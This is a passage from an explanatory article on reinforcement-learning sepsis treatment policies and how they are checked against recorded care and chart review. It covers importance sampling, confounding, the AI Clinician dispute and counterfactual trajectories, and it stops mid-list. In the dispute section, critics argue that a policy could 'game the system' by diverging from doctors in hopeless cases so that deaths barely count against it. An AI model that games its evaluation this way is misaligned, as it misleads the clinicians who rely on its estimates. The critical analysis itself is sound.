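# Checking Treatment Policies Learned from Patient Records against Real Care and Chart Review

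## How a sepsis treatment policy is learned from hospital records

A treatment policy is a rule that recommends a treatment for each state a patient may be in. Researchers can compute such a rule, called a learned policy, from past hospital records by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose result may show only at the end. The treatment that clinicians gave, as shown in the data, is called recorded care, or the behaviour policy in technical papers. If no patient has ever been treated on the learned policy's advice, the evidence for or against it has to come from the records too. Researchers compare its recommendations with recorded care, estimate how patients would have fared under it, and read individual patients' charts to see whether those estimates make medical sense. Much of this work concerns sepsis in intensive care.

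### Sepsis and the dosing problem

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Oczkowski, Rochwerg and colleagues (2026) report in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* that it causes about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. The current consensus definition, Sepsis-3, requires an infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades how severe an intensive care patient's organ failure is. The review *Liberal Versus Restrictive Fluid Therapy in the Early Management of Sepsis* reports that between 17 and 26 percent of patients with sepsis die in hospital, as do about 45 percent of those in septic shock, where the circulation is failing.

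While antibiotics treat the infection, doctors have to keep blood flowing to the organs, which they do in two main ways. They give intravenous fluid to fill the blood vessels, and a vasopressor, such as norepinephrine, to narrow the vessels and raise blood pressure. Both can do harm, because too much fluid collects in the tissues and lungs, and a vasopressor can reduce the blood supply to the organs it is meant to protect.

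How much fluid and vasopressor to give, and when, is uncertain even in the official guidance. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) rates the evidence behind each recommendation. The advice to give at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours (about two litres for a 70 kg adult) is based on low-certainty evidence. The advice to start with fluid and add a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low is based on very low-certainty evidence. For patients who still have poor circulation after the first 30 mL/kg, the guidelines allow either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid.

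A large randomised trial, ARISE FLUIDS, has since compared the two approaches directly. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock, at 51 sites, to either early vasopressors with little fluid or more fluid with later vasopressors. Over the first day, the groups differed by about 1.1 litres of fluid. At 90 days, the median patient in each group had spent 76 days alive and out of hospital (95 percent confidence interval for the difference, −2.7 to 2.7 days). Fluid on the lungs was more common in the group given more fluid (5.0 against 0.6 percent). These averages leave open whether some patients do better with early vasopressors and others with more fluid. A policy fitted to each patient's condition would account for any such differences.

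Treatment for sepsis varies. *The Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, an observational study of 591 patients with suspected sepsis and low blood pressure in 70 hospitals, found that the middle half received between 3.0 and 5.7 litres of fluid by the end of the first day, and 30 percent started a vasopressor in that time. Some of this variation reflects differences between patients, but doctors also disagree about how to treat the same patient. In *Heterogeneity in Responding to Clinical Vignettes Depicting Sepsis*, most clinicians who read a written case chose to give fluid, while a substantial number recommended none even at the start. This disagreement is useful for learning from records, because if every doctor gave the same dose to the same kind of patient, the records would contain no information about any other dose.

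### States, actions, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning requires the clinical problem to be put in a fixed form. The table follows an invented patient, a 64-year-old man with pneumonia, over three steps of four hours each. Lactate, which appears in the table, is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.

| Hours | State (a few of the measurements) | Action in recorded care | Reward |
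|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Mean arterial pressure 57 mm Hg, lactate 4.1 mmol/L | 1,000 mL fluid, no vasopressor | 0 |
| 4–8 | Mean arterial pressure 61 mm Hg, lactate 3.4 mmol/L | 400 mL fluid, norepinephrine 0.10 µg/kg/min | 0 |
| 8–12 | Mean arterial pressure 70 mm Hg, lactate 2.0 mmol/L | 100 mL fluid, norepinephrine 0.05 µg/kg/min | +100 (alive at 90 days) |

The *state* is a summary of the patient at one time. The *action* is the treatment chosen, here a pair of doses. The *reward* is a score for the outcome. It is zero during the stay, then +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if he has died. The full sequence of states, actions and rewards is his *trajectory*. A *policy* assigns an action to every state, including states this man never entered.

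The usual framework, a Markov decision process, adds the strong assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Earlier events in the stay affect the prediction only if the state includes them. For example, if the state lists only the latest vasopressor dose, the calculation is the same whether the infusion has run for two hours or two days.

Rewards further off count for slightly less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, the man's +100, two steps ahead, is worth 0.99² × 100, or about 98, at the start of his stay. The *value* of a policy is the average of such totals over all the patients it would treat. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give a rough conversion between value and mortality. If a fraction *m* of patients die and stays last *T* steps on average, then

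V ≈ γ^T × (100(1 − m) − 100m).

In the cohort, 21 percent of patients died and stays averaged 13 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.95 the value of the doctors' policy was about 30. The formula can also be used to estimate the death rate implied by a policy's value when a paper reports only the value.

To find a better policy, the computer needs a value for each action in each state. It gets this by counting. Suppose the records hold 100 occasions on which a patient in the man's first state received a litre of fluid and no vasopressor. In 60 of them the patient moved to a state with a value of 80, in 30 to a state with a value of 40, and in 10 he died. The action is then worth 0.99 × (0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 40) + 0.1 × (−100), or 49.4. In general,

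Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, T is the proportion of recorded cases that moved from s to s′ after action a, R is the reward on arrival and V is the value of the new state. If less fluid with early norepinephrine works out at 62 in the same state, the learned policy recommends that instead. The doctors' litre of fluid then makes this a disagreement case, a point in a patient's stay where the learned policy and recorded care differ. Changing the action in one state alters the value of every state that leads to it, so the computer recalculates all the values, picks the best action in each state again, and repeats until the choices stop changing. This procedure is called policy iteration.

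In a game or a simulator, a reinforcement learning program can try an action and observe the results. Gottesman and colleagues remark that evaluation would be easy if researchers could do the same with a treatment policy, by treating many patients according to it and averaging the outcomes. But a bad policy could kill patients, so nobody may run that experiment without some prior evidence that the new strategy could be better than current practice. That evidence comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses only data from recorded care to estimate how well a learned policy would do.

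### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Komorowski, Celi and colleagues learned it from MIMIC-III, a public, de-identified database of intensive care stays at one Boston hospital. They used 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis, of whom 18.9 percent died within 90 days. They tested the policy on a second American database, the eICU Research Institute Database, with 79,073 admissions from 128 intensive care units. That database lacked 90-day survival, so they used death in hospital as the outcome.

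For each patient, the researchers extracted 48 variables (demographic details, vital signs, laboratory results, and fluids and vasopressors received) in four-hour steps for up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. A clustering algorithm sorted these four-hour snapshots into 750 groups of similar ones, and each group became a state. Two further states stood for death and discharge. The researchers divided fluid volume into five levels, from none to more than 530 mL in four hours, and vasopressor dose into another five, which gives 25 possible actions. Rewards were +100 for survival to 90 days and −100 for death. As a safeguard, they restricted the policy to treatments that clinicians had given reasonably often and dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They built 500 versions of the policy from different random selections of 80 percent of the Boston data, scored each on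 the remaining 20 percent, and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound.

The policy chooses only among the 25 combinations and does not control other treatments, such as antibiotics and surgery. The choice of which actions to include can distort a policy in ways its designers do not foresee. When Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that could decide only whether to put a patient on a breathing tube, it recommended the tube noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had no other way to respond to patients who needed more care. Once they added fluids and vasopressors to the options, it no longer recommended the tube too often.

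Komorowski and colleagues reported a median estimated value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy in the test database, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians' own treatment. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than patients had received, and it would have raised the share of time patients spent on vasopressors from 17 to 30 percent. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones, and rose as doses moved further above or below them. Based on these results, the researchers hoped that such a system might improve outcomes, but they stated that it would need prospective evaluation in clinical trials.

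The estimated value of 84.5 corresponds to about 8 deaths per 100 patients without the discount, and fewer with it. In the test database, 16.4 percent of patients died in hospital. Taken literally, the estimate implies that better dosing of two familiar treatments would cut mortality by half or more. There was no such reduction in ARISE FLUIDS, though it compared two fixed strategies and could not test doses fitted to each patient's state. The estimate also depends on reweighting recorded patients, which Gottesman and colleagues found unreliable for sepsis data.

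Many groups have used the same method. Catling, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) searched the literature up to September 2021 for *Data-driven decision support for individualised cardiovascular resuscitation in sepsis* and found 26 studies that used reinforcement learning to recommend fluids and vasopressors. Of these, 22 used MIMIC data, and only one included any prospective validation. Interest extends beyond sepsis. The search for *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, a 2025 review, returned 1,594 articles from 2014 to 2024, although this count is from before screening and many will have been irrelevant.

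Researchers continue to develop new policies. A 2026 conference paper by Tao, Qin and colleagues, *Delphi*, presented a sepsis policy that still relies on MIMIC-III and the AI Clinician's method of preparing the data. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to steroid doses, also using only retrospective data. Neither paper is evidence of routine use at the bedside. A 2026 review of sepsis therapy, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, treats careful validation and prospective evaluation as prerequisites for deployment.

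### Confounding

The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the AI Clinician's is weaker support for its policy than it sounds, because doctors do not choose doses at random. A confounder is something that influenced both the treatment given and the outcome, and the main one in intensive care is how ill the patient was.

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem using an imaginary hospital where every patient is either "healthy" or "sick" and doctors reserve aggressive treatment mainly for the sick. Some invented numbers illustrate how misleading this can be.

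| | Aggressive treatment | Little treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Healthier patients | 1 of 50 died (2%) | 18 of 450 died (4%) |
| Sicker patients | 180 of 450 died (40%) | 30 of 50 died (60%) |
| All patients | 181 of 500 died (36%) | 48 of 500 died (10%) |

Treatment lowers mortality in both groups, but an algorithm given only the bottom row will estimate that treatment more than triples the risk of death, and its best policy will be to treat nobody. Adding severity to the state fixes this because treated and untreated patients are then compared within each row. This works only for measured confounders. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can establish that the data include every confounder, so people who know the disease have to judge whether an important one is missing.

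Something similar to the table's bottom row happens in practice. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that policies learned from MIMIC-III tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The data included almost no severely ill patients who went untreated, so the algorithm had no outcomes to compare with the poor results of treatment, and it rated the rarely tried alternative higher.

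A similar doubt applies to the AI Clinician's matching result. Vasopressor doses matched the recommendation 58 percent of the time, but patients received vasopressors only 17 percent of the time. If both percentages count the same four-hour steps, at least 41 of those 58 percentage points come from steps where the patient got no vasopressor and the policy recommended little or none. Patients who need no vasopressor are less ill to begin with, so their mortality would be low whether the policy's advice was good or bad.

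### What a chart holds that the state does not

The state is a short list of numbers, and clustering simplifies it further by giving all the patients in a group the same recommendation. The recommendations depend heavily on how the computer draws the groups. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same sepsis data into 100 groups several times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering algorithm. The later runs recommended the same treatment as the first run only about 26 percent of the time.

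A patient's chart contains far more than the state, including the reason for admission, operations, scans, the nurses' and doctors' notes, and what the family and the team decided. Ji and colleagues, who rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, read two charts in full. The first was for a woman whose state looked close to normal, apart from a slightly raised white cell count. According to the notes, she had just had coronary bypass surgery, had woken and come off the ventilator without trouble, and was receiving drugs to *remove* fluid. The second was for a man admitted after a collapse. His scans showed a large mass in the right lung, which proved to be stage IIIA cancer. Twelve days after the end of the data window, he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care, and he died soon afterwards.

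The state did not include surgery, tumours or decisions for comfort care, each of which can change what counts as good treatment. Surgery explains why a patient needed blood pressure support for only a few hours. A tumour can determine the outcome whatever the dose of fluid. A decision for comfort care changes the goal of treatment, but the policy's reward still depends only on survival. Komorowski and colleagues had tried to exclude patients whose treatment was withdrawn by looking for cases where vasopressors were stopped at the end of the data window and the patient died within 24 hours. This rule would miss a decision made twelve days later.

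The state can also contain information that the doctors did not yet have. MIMIC-III records a laboratory result at the time the blood was drawn, but the result may have reached the ward hours later. Komorowski and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. The policy may recommend a treatment earlier than the doctor did because it used a lactate value that nobody at the bedside had seen yet.

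### What an audit may ask

Checking a learned policy against real care can mean asking any of several questions, which call for different evidence. One is whether the policy differs from the recorded care, and comparing doses is enough to answer it. The doctors of the invented man with pneumonia gave him a litre of fluid, while the policy recommends less fluid and early norepinephrine, but this difference does not show which treatment was right.

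Hospital records cannot show directly whether his outcome would have differed under the policy, because he received only one of the two treatments. Estimating this requires a model of how patients respond to treatment and the assumption that the state includes the important confounders. He was alive at 90 days, so the policy could not have improved his result under a reward that counts only survival, even if it would have spared him a week on a ventilator.

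A clinician has to read a patient's chart to judge whether the model's prediction is believable for that patient. Suppose the model predicts that less fluid would have brought him home in a day, but the notes describe a lung abscess that surgeons drained on day four. The clinician can reject that prediction without knowing how he would have fared on less fluid. Whether a policy is right about one patient doesn't determine how well it does on average across thousands.

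## What comparisons across all patients can show

Most papers on learned policies for sepsis report averages over the whole cohort. They compare recommended doses with recorded ones, plot mortality against the gap between the two, or estimate how many patients would have survived under the policy. These comparisons nominally use every patient in the data and require no chart review.

### Recommended and recorded doses

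The simplest comparison counts how often doctors gave each dose level and how often the policy recommended it, across every step of every stay. This shows whether the policy tends to recommend more or less treatment than doctors gave. In *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, the policy recommended about as much fluid as the doctors gave, but it would have put 14.1 percent of patients on vasopressors in the first two hours after sepsis began, compared with the 10.7 percent whom doctors treated.

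Such totals don't show who gets the drug. The AI Clinician would have raised the share of time on vasopressors from 17 to 30 percent. It could have done this by keeping every recorded infusion and adding others, in which case it disagreed with the doctors about whether to give the drug 13 percent of the time. The disagreement would be 47 percent if it instead stopped all the recorded infusions and started the drug at other times. Researchers can tell these cases apart by tabulating the recommended dose against the recorded dose at each step, and they learn more if they split that table by severity.

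A dose table can show an odd recommendation without showing its cause. Gottesman and colleagues saw that their policies undertreated the sickest patients and overused breathing tubes, but had to examine the data and the list of possible actions to find out why.

A policy's rate of agreement with doctors also depends on choices that have little to do with medicine. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated the clustering from a new random start, agreement between the policies was only 26 percent. When they raised the number of groups from 100 to 200, agreement with the original policy fell to 14 percent. If a technical setting can change most of a policy's recommendations, its rate of agreement with doctors is partly arbitrary.

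### Mortality and the dose gap

For each patient, many researchers then average the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended. They group patients by the size of this average gap and plot the proportion who died in each group. The plot is usually a U-shaped curve, with the lowest mortality where the gap is zero. The AI Clinician's matching result came from plots of this kind.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the curve for their own learned policy and found the expected U shape. They then drew it for two clearly bad policies, one that picks doses at random and one that never treats, and got U-shaped curves for both. For vasopressors, the three policies were indistinguishable.

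The no-treatment policy always recommends a dose of zero, so the gap is the dose the patient received, and the curve plots mortality against that dose. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often.

The learned policy produces much the same curve because of how researchers group the doses. Each drug has one level for no treatment and four levels for the quartiles of the doses given. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical dose in every quartile but the top one is close to zero on the scale of the plot. If a patient received 1,000 mL of fluid in four hours, a policy that recommends none differs from the actual dose by 1,000 mL. One that recommends a low level, say 50 mL, differs by 950 mL, so the two points almost coincide. Only recommending the top level would move this patient far along the axis.

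Another problem is that averaging over a stay lets opposite errors cancel. A patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues acknowledged this in a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), and redrew the plots using each patient's total absolute gap, which prevents the cancelling. But that total grows with the length of the stay, and sicker patients may stay longer, so severity can still affect the curve.

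Gottesman and colleagues advise against using the plot at all. Dose levels of equal width would separate the policies better, but nearly all observations would then fall into the lowest few levels, with very little data on severe patients. Anyone who still uses the plot should at least draw the random and no-treatment curves on the same axes. If the learned policy's curve looks like those curves, the plot is not evidence in favour of the policy.

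### Importance sampling

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate the value of the policy itself. The commonest method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) still uses a form of it as a standard measure. The basic estimator is

V̂ = (1/N) Σ wₙRₙ,

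where N is the number of patients, Rₙ is the total reward for patient n, and wₙ is that patient's weight. The weight is a product over all the time steps of the stay:

wₙ = Π π_e(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ).

Here π_e is the probability that the learned policy would choose the recorded action in that state, and π_b is the probability that the doctors would. Researchers don't know π_b, so they estimate it from the records. If the probabilities are right, there are no unmeasured confounders and there are enough patients, the policy's estimated value approaches its true value.

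The main obstacle is the number of patients left in the estimate. A deterministic policy recommends one action in each state, so the numerator is 1 if the doctors took that action and 0 if they did not. A single 0 makes the whole product 0. The invented man with pneumonia drops out at his first step because he received a litre of fluid and the policy recommended less. His recovery has no effect on the estimate, even if his doctors followed the policy for the rest of his stay.

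The table shows how quickly patients disappear if, in every state, doctors choose the recommended action 40 percent of the time.

| Length of stay | Patients who match at every step | Weight of each matching patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (4 hours) | 40% | 2.5 |
| 3 steps (12 hours) | 6.4% | 15.6 |
| 6 steps (24 hours) | 0.4% | 244 |
| 13 steps (52 hours) | 0.0007% | 149,000 |

Most long stays get no weight. If a patient's care matched the policy over 13 steps, that patient would count as much as 9,500 patients combined whose care matched over three steps.

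Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test data, but on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. The paper calls this count the effective sample size. Those patients were not typical, because their stays averaged 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 steps for all patients. The researchers also tried a policy that always takes the doctors' most common action, which is the deterministic policy closest to the doctors' practice. Only 167 patients had a non-zero weight under that policy, and their stays averaged 6 steps.

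Counting non-zero weights can overstate how much data an estimate uses, because one weight may be far larger than the rest. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use the more informative definition

ESS = (Σ wₙ)² / Σ wₙ².

For 25 patients with equal weights, the effective sample size is 25. If one patient has a weight of 100 and the other 24 each have a weight of 1, it is about 1.5, and the estimate depends largely on that one patient's record.

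To see what such weights do in practice, Gottesman and colleagues split their data at random 50 times, learned a policy from each training set and estimated its value on the remaining patients. The unweighted estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

V̂ = Σ wₙRₙ / Σ wₙ.

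Weighting gives more realistic values but introduces some bias. The researchers warn that the wild unweighted results should also reduce confidence in the weighted ones.

With a weighted estimator, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors appeared better than the learned policy, the doctors' treatment and random doses. Only patients who had received neither treatment had a non-zero weight under that policy, and they were at lower risk to begin with, so the estimator was comparing their survival with that of everyone else.

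### Estimates that use a model

Researchers can avoid the weights by estimating the policy's value from a model of how patients respond to treatment. These estimates vary much less from sample to sample, but any error in the model carries over into them. In Gottesman and colleagues' experiment, the model-based estimate of the learned policy's value was about 70.

This cannot be right, given the conversion between mortality and value. By that conversion, the doctors' policy has a value of about 30. If every patient survived and stays were just as long, the value would be only 0.95¹³ × 100, or about 51. For the value to reach 70, the average stay would also have to fall to about 7 steps.

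The discount also makes the AI Clinician's estimated value harder to believe. If we ignore the discount, the value implies about 8 deaths per 100 patients. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the average stay of 14.4 steps that Komorowski and colleagues give in their reply, it implies about 1 death per 100. This figure is rough because stay length may differ between databases, but the same calculation gives the doctors' policy a value of about 58, close to the one reported.

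Doubly robust estimators combine a model with importance weights. For a single decision, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, give the form

V̂(s) + [π_e(a | s) / π_b(a | s)] × (r − R̂(s, a)).

The estimate starts from the model's predicted value, V̂, and applies the weight only to the difference between the actual reward r and the predicted reward R̂. If the model predicts well, this difference is small, so an extreme weight distorts the estimate less.

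When Gottesman and colleagues used a weighted doubly robust estimator, the learned policy seemed better than the doctors', but this advantage disappeared with the weighted estimator that used no model. They attribute the difference partly to the model's overly favorable predictions. Yu and Huang propose another estimator with lower variance and report that their policy would greatly reduce mortality. Lower variance makes an estimate more stable, but it cannot show how patients would have fared under the recommended treatment if no doctor gave it to them.

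### The dispute over the AI Clinician

A few months after the AI Clinician paper appeared, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) published a detailed critique, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Komorowski and colleagues replied the following month.

The critics first pointed out that in most of the original paper's 500 runs, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. Komorowski and colleagues replied that weighted importance sampling evaluates the zero-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest, so its value cannot be compared with the others. They denied that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This rules out the idea that the policy scored well simply by withholding treatment, but the patients whose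 treatment matched its advice may still have been healthier than the rest. To settle that, readers would need to know how many patients matched, how ill they were and how long they stayed. Gottesman and colleagues, who included Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, reported these figures for their own policy.

Jeter and colleagues also argued that the policy could "game the system" by differing from the doctors in difficult cases, since deaths in those cases would hardly count against it. Komorowski and colleagues replied that when the two disagree, little can be inferred about which was right, and that nothing indicated a bias towards the least sick patients. The critics overstated their case by suggesting that the weights had shaped the policy's training, which used policy iteration. But Komorowski and colleagues had picked the final policy out of 500 by its estimated value, which would have favoured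 a version that happened to disagree with the doctors about dying patients.

The critics also asked for evidence that the transition model fitted the data. Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patient courses under the doctors' policy. In the simulation, mortality was 22.47 percent and the average stay was 14.51 steps, compared with 22.5 percent and 14.42 steps in the data. If the comparison used the same data as the model, this match is weak evidence of fit, because a table of transitions built by counting will reproduce the average mortality and length of stay almost automatically, even if the next state depends on much earlier events. The match also doesn't show whether the model can predict what happens under a different policy.

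Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the method with one-hour steps on 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended target for hours while their version of the policy recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model trained on a different group of patients, and that one example proves little. They also wondered why the patient's doctors had tolerated a mean arterial pressure of 50 mm Hg for more than ten hours while barely increasing the vasopressor. They suspected some external reason that would not appear in the plotted blood pressures and doses.

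The two sides also disagreed about what the policy should aim for. The critics wanted rewards for short-term goals such as adequate blood pressure, and they worried that the policy might give vasopressors to patients whose pressure was normal. They also said that two-thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor and so did not need the system's help. Komorowski and colleagues replied that improving short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival, and that deciding when to start a drug is one of the hardest parts of treatment. Their policy mostly proposed low vasopressor doses for more patients, and they cited a trial in which early norepinephrine improved control of shock. In the later ARISE FLUIDS trial, however, early vasopressors did not increase days alive and out of hospital. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that the policy might have learned some wrong decisions and said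 it was not ready for clinical use.

As evidence that the policy avoided rare treatments, they reported that doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5 percent of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, doctors had taken it 5 percent of the time or less. A 5 percent threshold may exclude treatments that doctors almost never try, but it doesn't provide enough data for importance sampling. If doctors follow the advice 5 percent of the time at each step, only one patient in 8,000 will match it for three steps in a row.

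The two groups also disagreed about the second database. In the Boston data, patients who received about 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended had nearly twice the mortality of those who matched, but the second database showed no such increase. Jeter and colleagues doubted that the policy performed equally well in both. Komorowski and colleagues pointed out that the Boston test set was much smaller (3,417 patients against 80,257) and that medical research had not settled whether giving less fluid is harmful. These explanations are reasonable, but they also weaken the original plots as evidence for the policy. Both groups accepted that the plots had serious limits. Jeter and colleagues noted that a patient who received extra fluid may have been sicker from the start.

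Finally, Jeter and colleagues criticised the four-hour steps. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can fall, a doctor can start a vasopressor and the pressure can recover. The summary may then show a normal pressure and a vasopressor, so the policy could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data. Sun and Tang have since compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on MIMIC-III. The results depended on how they trained the policy, but one- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable performance overall when they used a fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour. This supports the criticism, although the performance is again an off-policy estimate. Shorter steps also add factors to each patient's weight, which makes importance sampling less stable.

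### Later re-examinations

Papers still make large claims based on estimated outcomes. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports estimated sepsis mortality 19.6 percent lower than under the best competing method. The 2022 policy paper also presented the relation between mortality and dose gaps as evidence, although Gottesman and colleagues had shown four years earlier that useless policies produce the same pattern.

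Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested the evaluation methods themselves in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They ran 17,550 evaluations on MIMIC-III sepsis data, varying the policy, the measure, the patient group and the reward. They included simple policies, such as random doses and maximum doses, which no sound method should rate above the doctors. The table gives some of their results for a reward based on an early-warning score of how ill the patient is. Higher values (closer to zero) are better, and the doctors' actual result was −4.39.

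| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network (a reinforcement learning method) | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Imitation of the doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |

Random doses scored higher than the doctors' doses under weighted importance sampling. With the doubly robust method, every policy scored far higher than the doctors, including the policy of giving everyone the maximum dose. The Deep Q-network scored well under both methods even though its choices rarely matched the doctors'. Its agreement score was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for the policy that imitated them.

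The ranking changed when the reward was based on survival alone. The learned policies then generally did better than the simple ones, and a different learning method ranked first. Luo and colleagues also found one group of patients for whom a learned policy beat imitation on nearly every measure, which they see as a sign that reinforcement learning could help to individualise treatment. Since this result relies partly on the same estimators, it is better treated as a reason to examine those patients more closely.

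They traced part of the problem to the estimated probabilities of the doctors' actions. Importance sampling divides by these probabilities, so the smallest ones have the most influence, and those were often the least accurate. Recalibrating the probabilities did not solve this, because it pushed more of them towards zero and made the largest weights even larger.

Researchers can reduce the number of zero weights by evaluating a less rigid policy. Sun and Tang assumed that their policy takes its recommended action 90 percent of the time and otherwise chooses as the doctors would. Each step where a doctor chose a different action then multiplies the weight by 0.1 instead of 0. More patients contribute to the estimate, but it describes a policy that partly follows the doctors. Sun and Tang also capped very large weights, at about 112 for a stay of 13 steps, which adds bias. Gottesman and colleagues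 had recommended a similar change to the policy, partly because a system that offers several reasonable treatments leaves room for the doctor's judgement.

Very small effective sample sizes remain common. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a random policy tested on 500 patients had an effective sample size of 1.0 because one patient carried almost 99 percent of the total weight. The paper also cites an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531 intensive care admissions from Lee and colleagues (2024). In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026), one estimator failed on MIMIC-III sepsis data because the weights barely overlapped, and the researchers left its results out of the comparison.

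Incomplete records can add to the bias. According to *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025), about 72 percent of patients in one sepsis dataset lacked a complete course of treatment within the study window because they left intensive care early or died. These patients are not a random sample, and importance sampling tends to give short records more weight.

Methods that avoid weights over the whole stay can still give estimates that mix the severity of illness with the effect of treatment. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) examined drugs to prevent blood clots in 44,894 Korean stroke patients. The effective sample size for importance sampling was 0.21 percent of the cohort, or about 94 patients, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which uses regression to estimate the value of a fixed policy. With a reward based mainly on disability after three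 months and early deterioration, the learned policy appeared slightly better than the doctors' (a gain of 0.0101, p = 0.0002). Rhee then subtracted from each patient's reward the outcome predicted from their condition on admission. The gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant.

If the calculation were exact, subtracting a number that depends only on the patient's condition at admission would lower the value of both policies equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. The fall in the difference therefore suggests that the original estimate had not fully separated severity from treatment. It may also have other causes, because the adjusted reward dropped separate terms for death and good recovery, and Rhee estimates that the adjustment could remove about a quarter of a real treatment effect.

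## Predicting what would have happened to one patient

An accurate average over a cohort does not show which patients a policy would have saved or harmed. To check the policy against a patient's chart, a clinician needs a prediction about that patient, for example that a woman who died on day three would have gone home under the policy. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) proposes a way to compute such predictions from a model of how patients move between states, which researchers often already have because they used it to learn the policy. A list of the policy's recommendations is hard to judge on its own, because any policy that improves on current care must sometimes differ from it. A predicted course also shows the effect that the model predicts for the recommended treatment.

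### Roll-outs and counterfactual trajectories

The simplest prediction is a model roll-out. The computer starts from the patient's first state, applies the policy's action, draws the next state at random from the model's transition probabilities, and repeats this until death or discharge. The result describes a new patient who starts in the same state.

In their slides for the paper, Oberst and Sontag illustrate why this is "not a fair comparison". A patient with an infection receives antibiotics and has a drug reaction. Doctors put him on a ventilator, he becomes agitated, and they sedate him. The learned policy would also have started with antibiotics. In a roll-out, the infection may clear at once by random draw. The patient then seems to do better under the policy, but only by luck, because the policy has so far given him the same treatment as his doctors did.

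A counterfactual trajectory keeps the chance events that the record reveals. Under the policy, the patient gets the same antibiotics and so has the same drug reaction. The two courses can differ only from the next step, when the policy recommends no action but the doctors chose ventilation. In the slides, the counterfactual patient then recovers and goes home. A clinician can examine that claim by asking whether someone with this reaction could have managed without a ventilator.

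Later events in a stay also give information about the patient. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) considers women who died of breast cancer after an insurer wrongly refused to pay for their scans. A woman who died soon after the refusal probably had a more aggressive cancer than one who died two years later, so the scans were less likely to have saved her. If both women started in the same state, a roll-out from that state gives them the same chance of survival.

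### Structural causal models

To carry a patient's luck from one course to another, the model has to represent luck explicitly. A structural causal model does this by writing each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. For the patient's next state, the equation is

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ),

where S is the state, A is the action and U is the noise. The noise stands for everything else that affects the next state, such as the strain of bacterium or an infusion line that came loose. Once the state, the action and the noise are fixed, the next state is certain. The noise must also be independent of the doctors' choice of treatment, which fails if there are unmeasured confounders.

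The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides the calculation of a counterfactual into three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer which values of the noise could have produced what happened to the patient.
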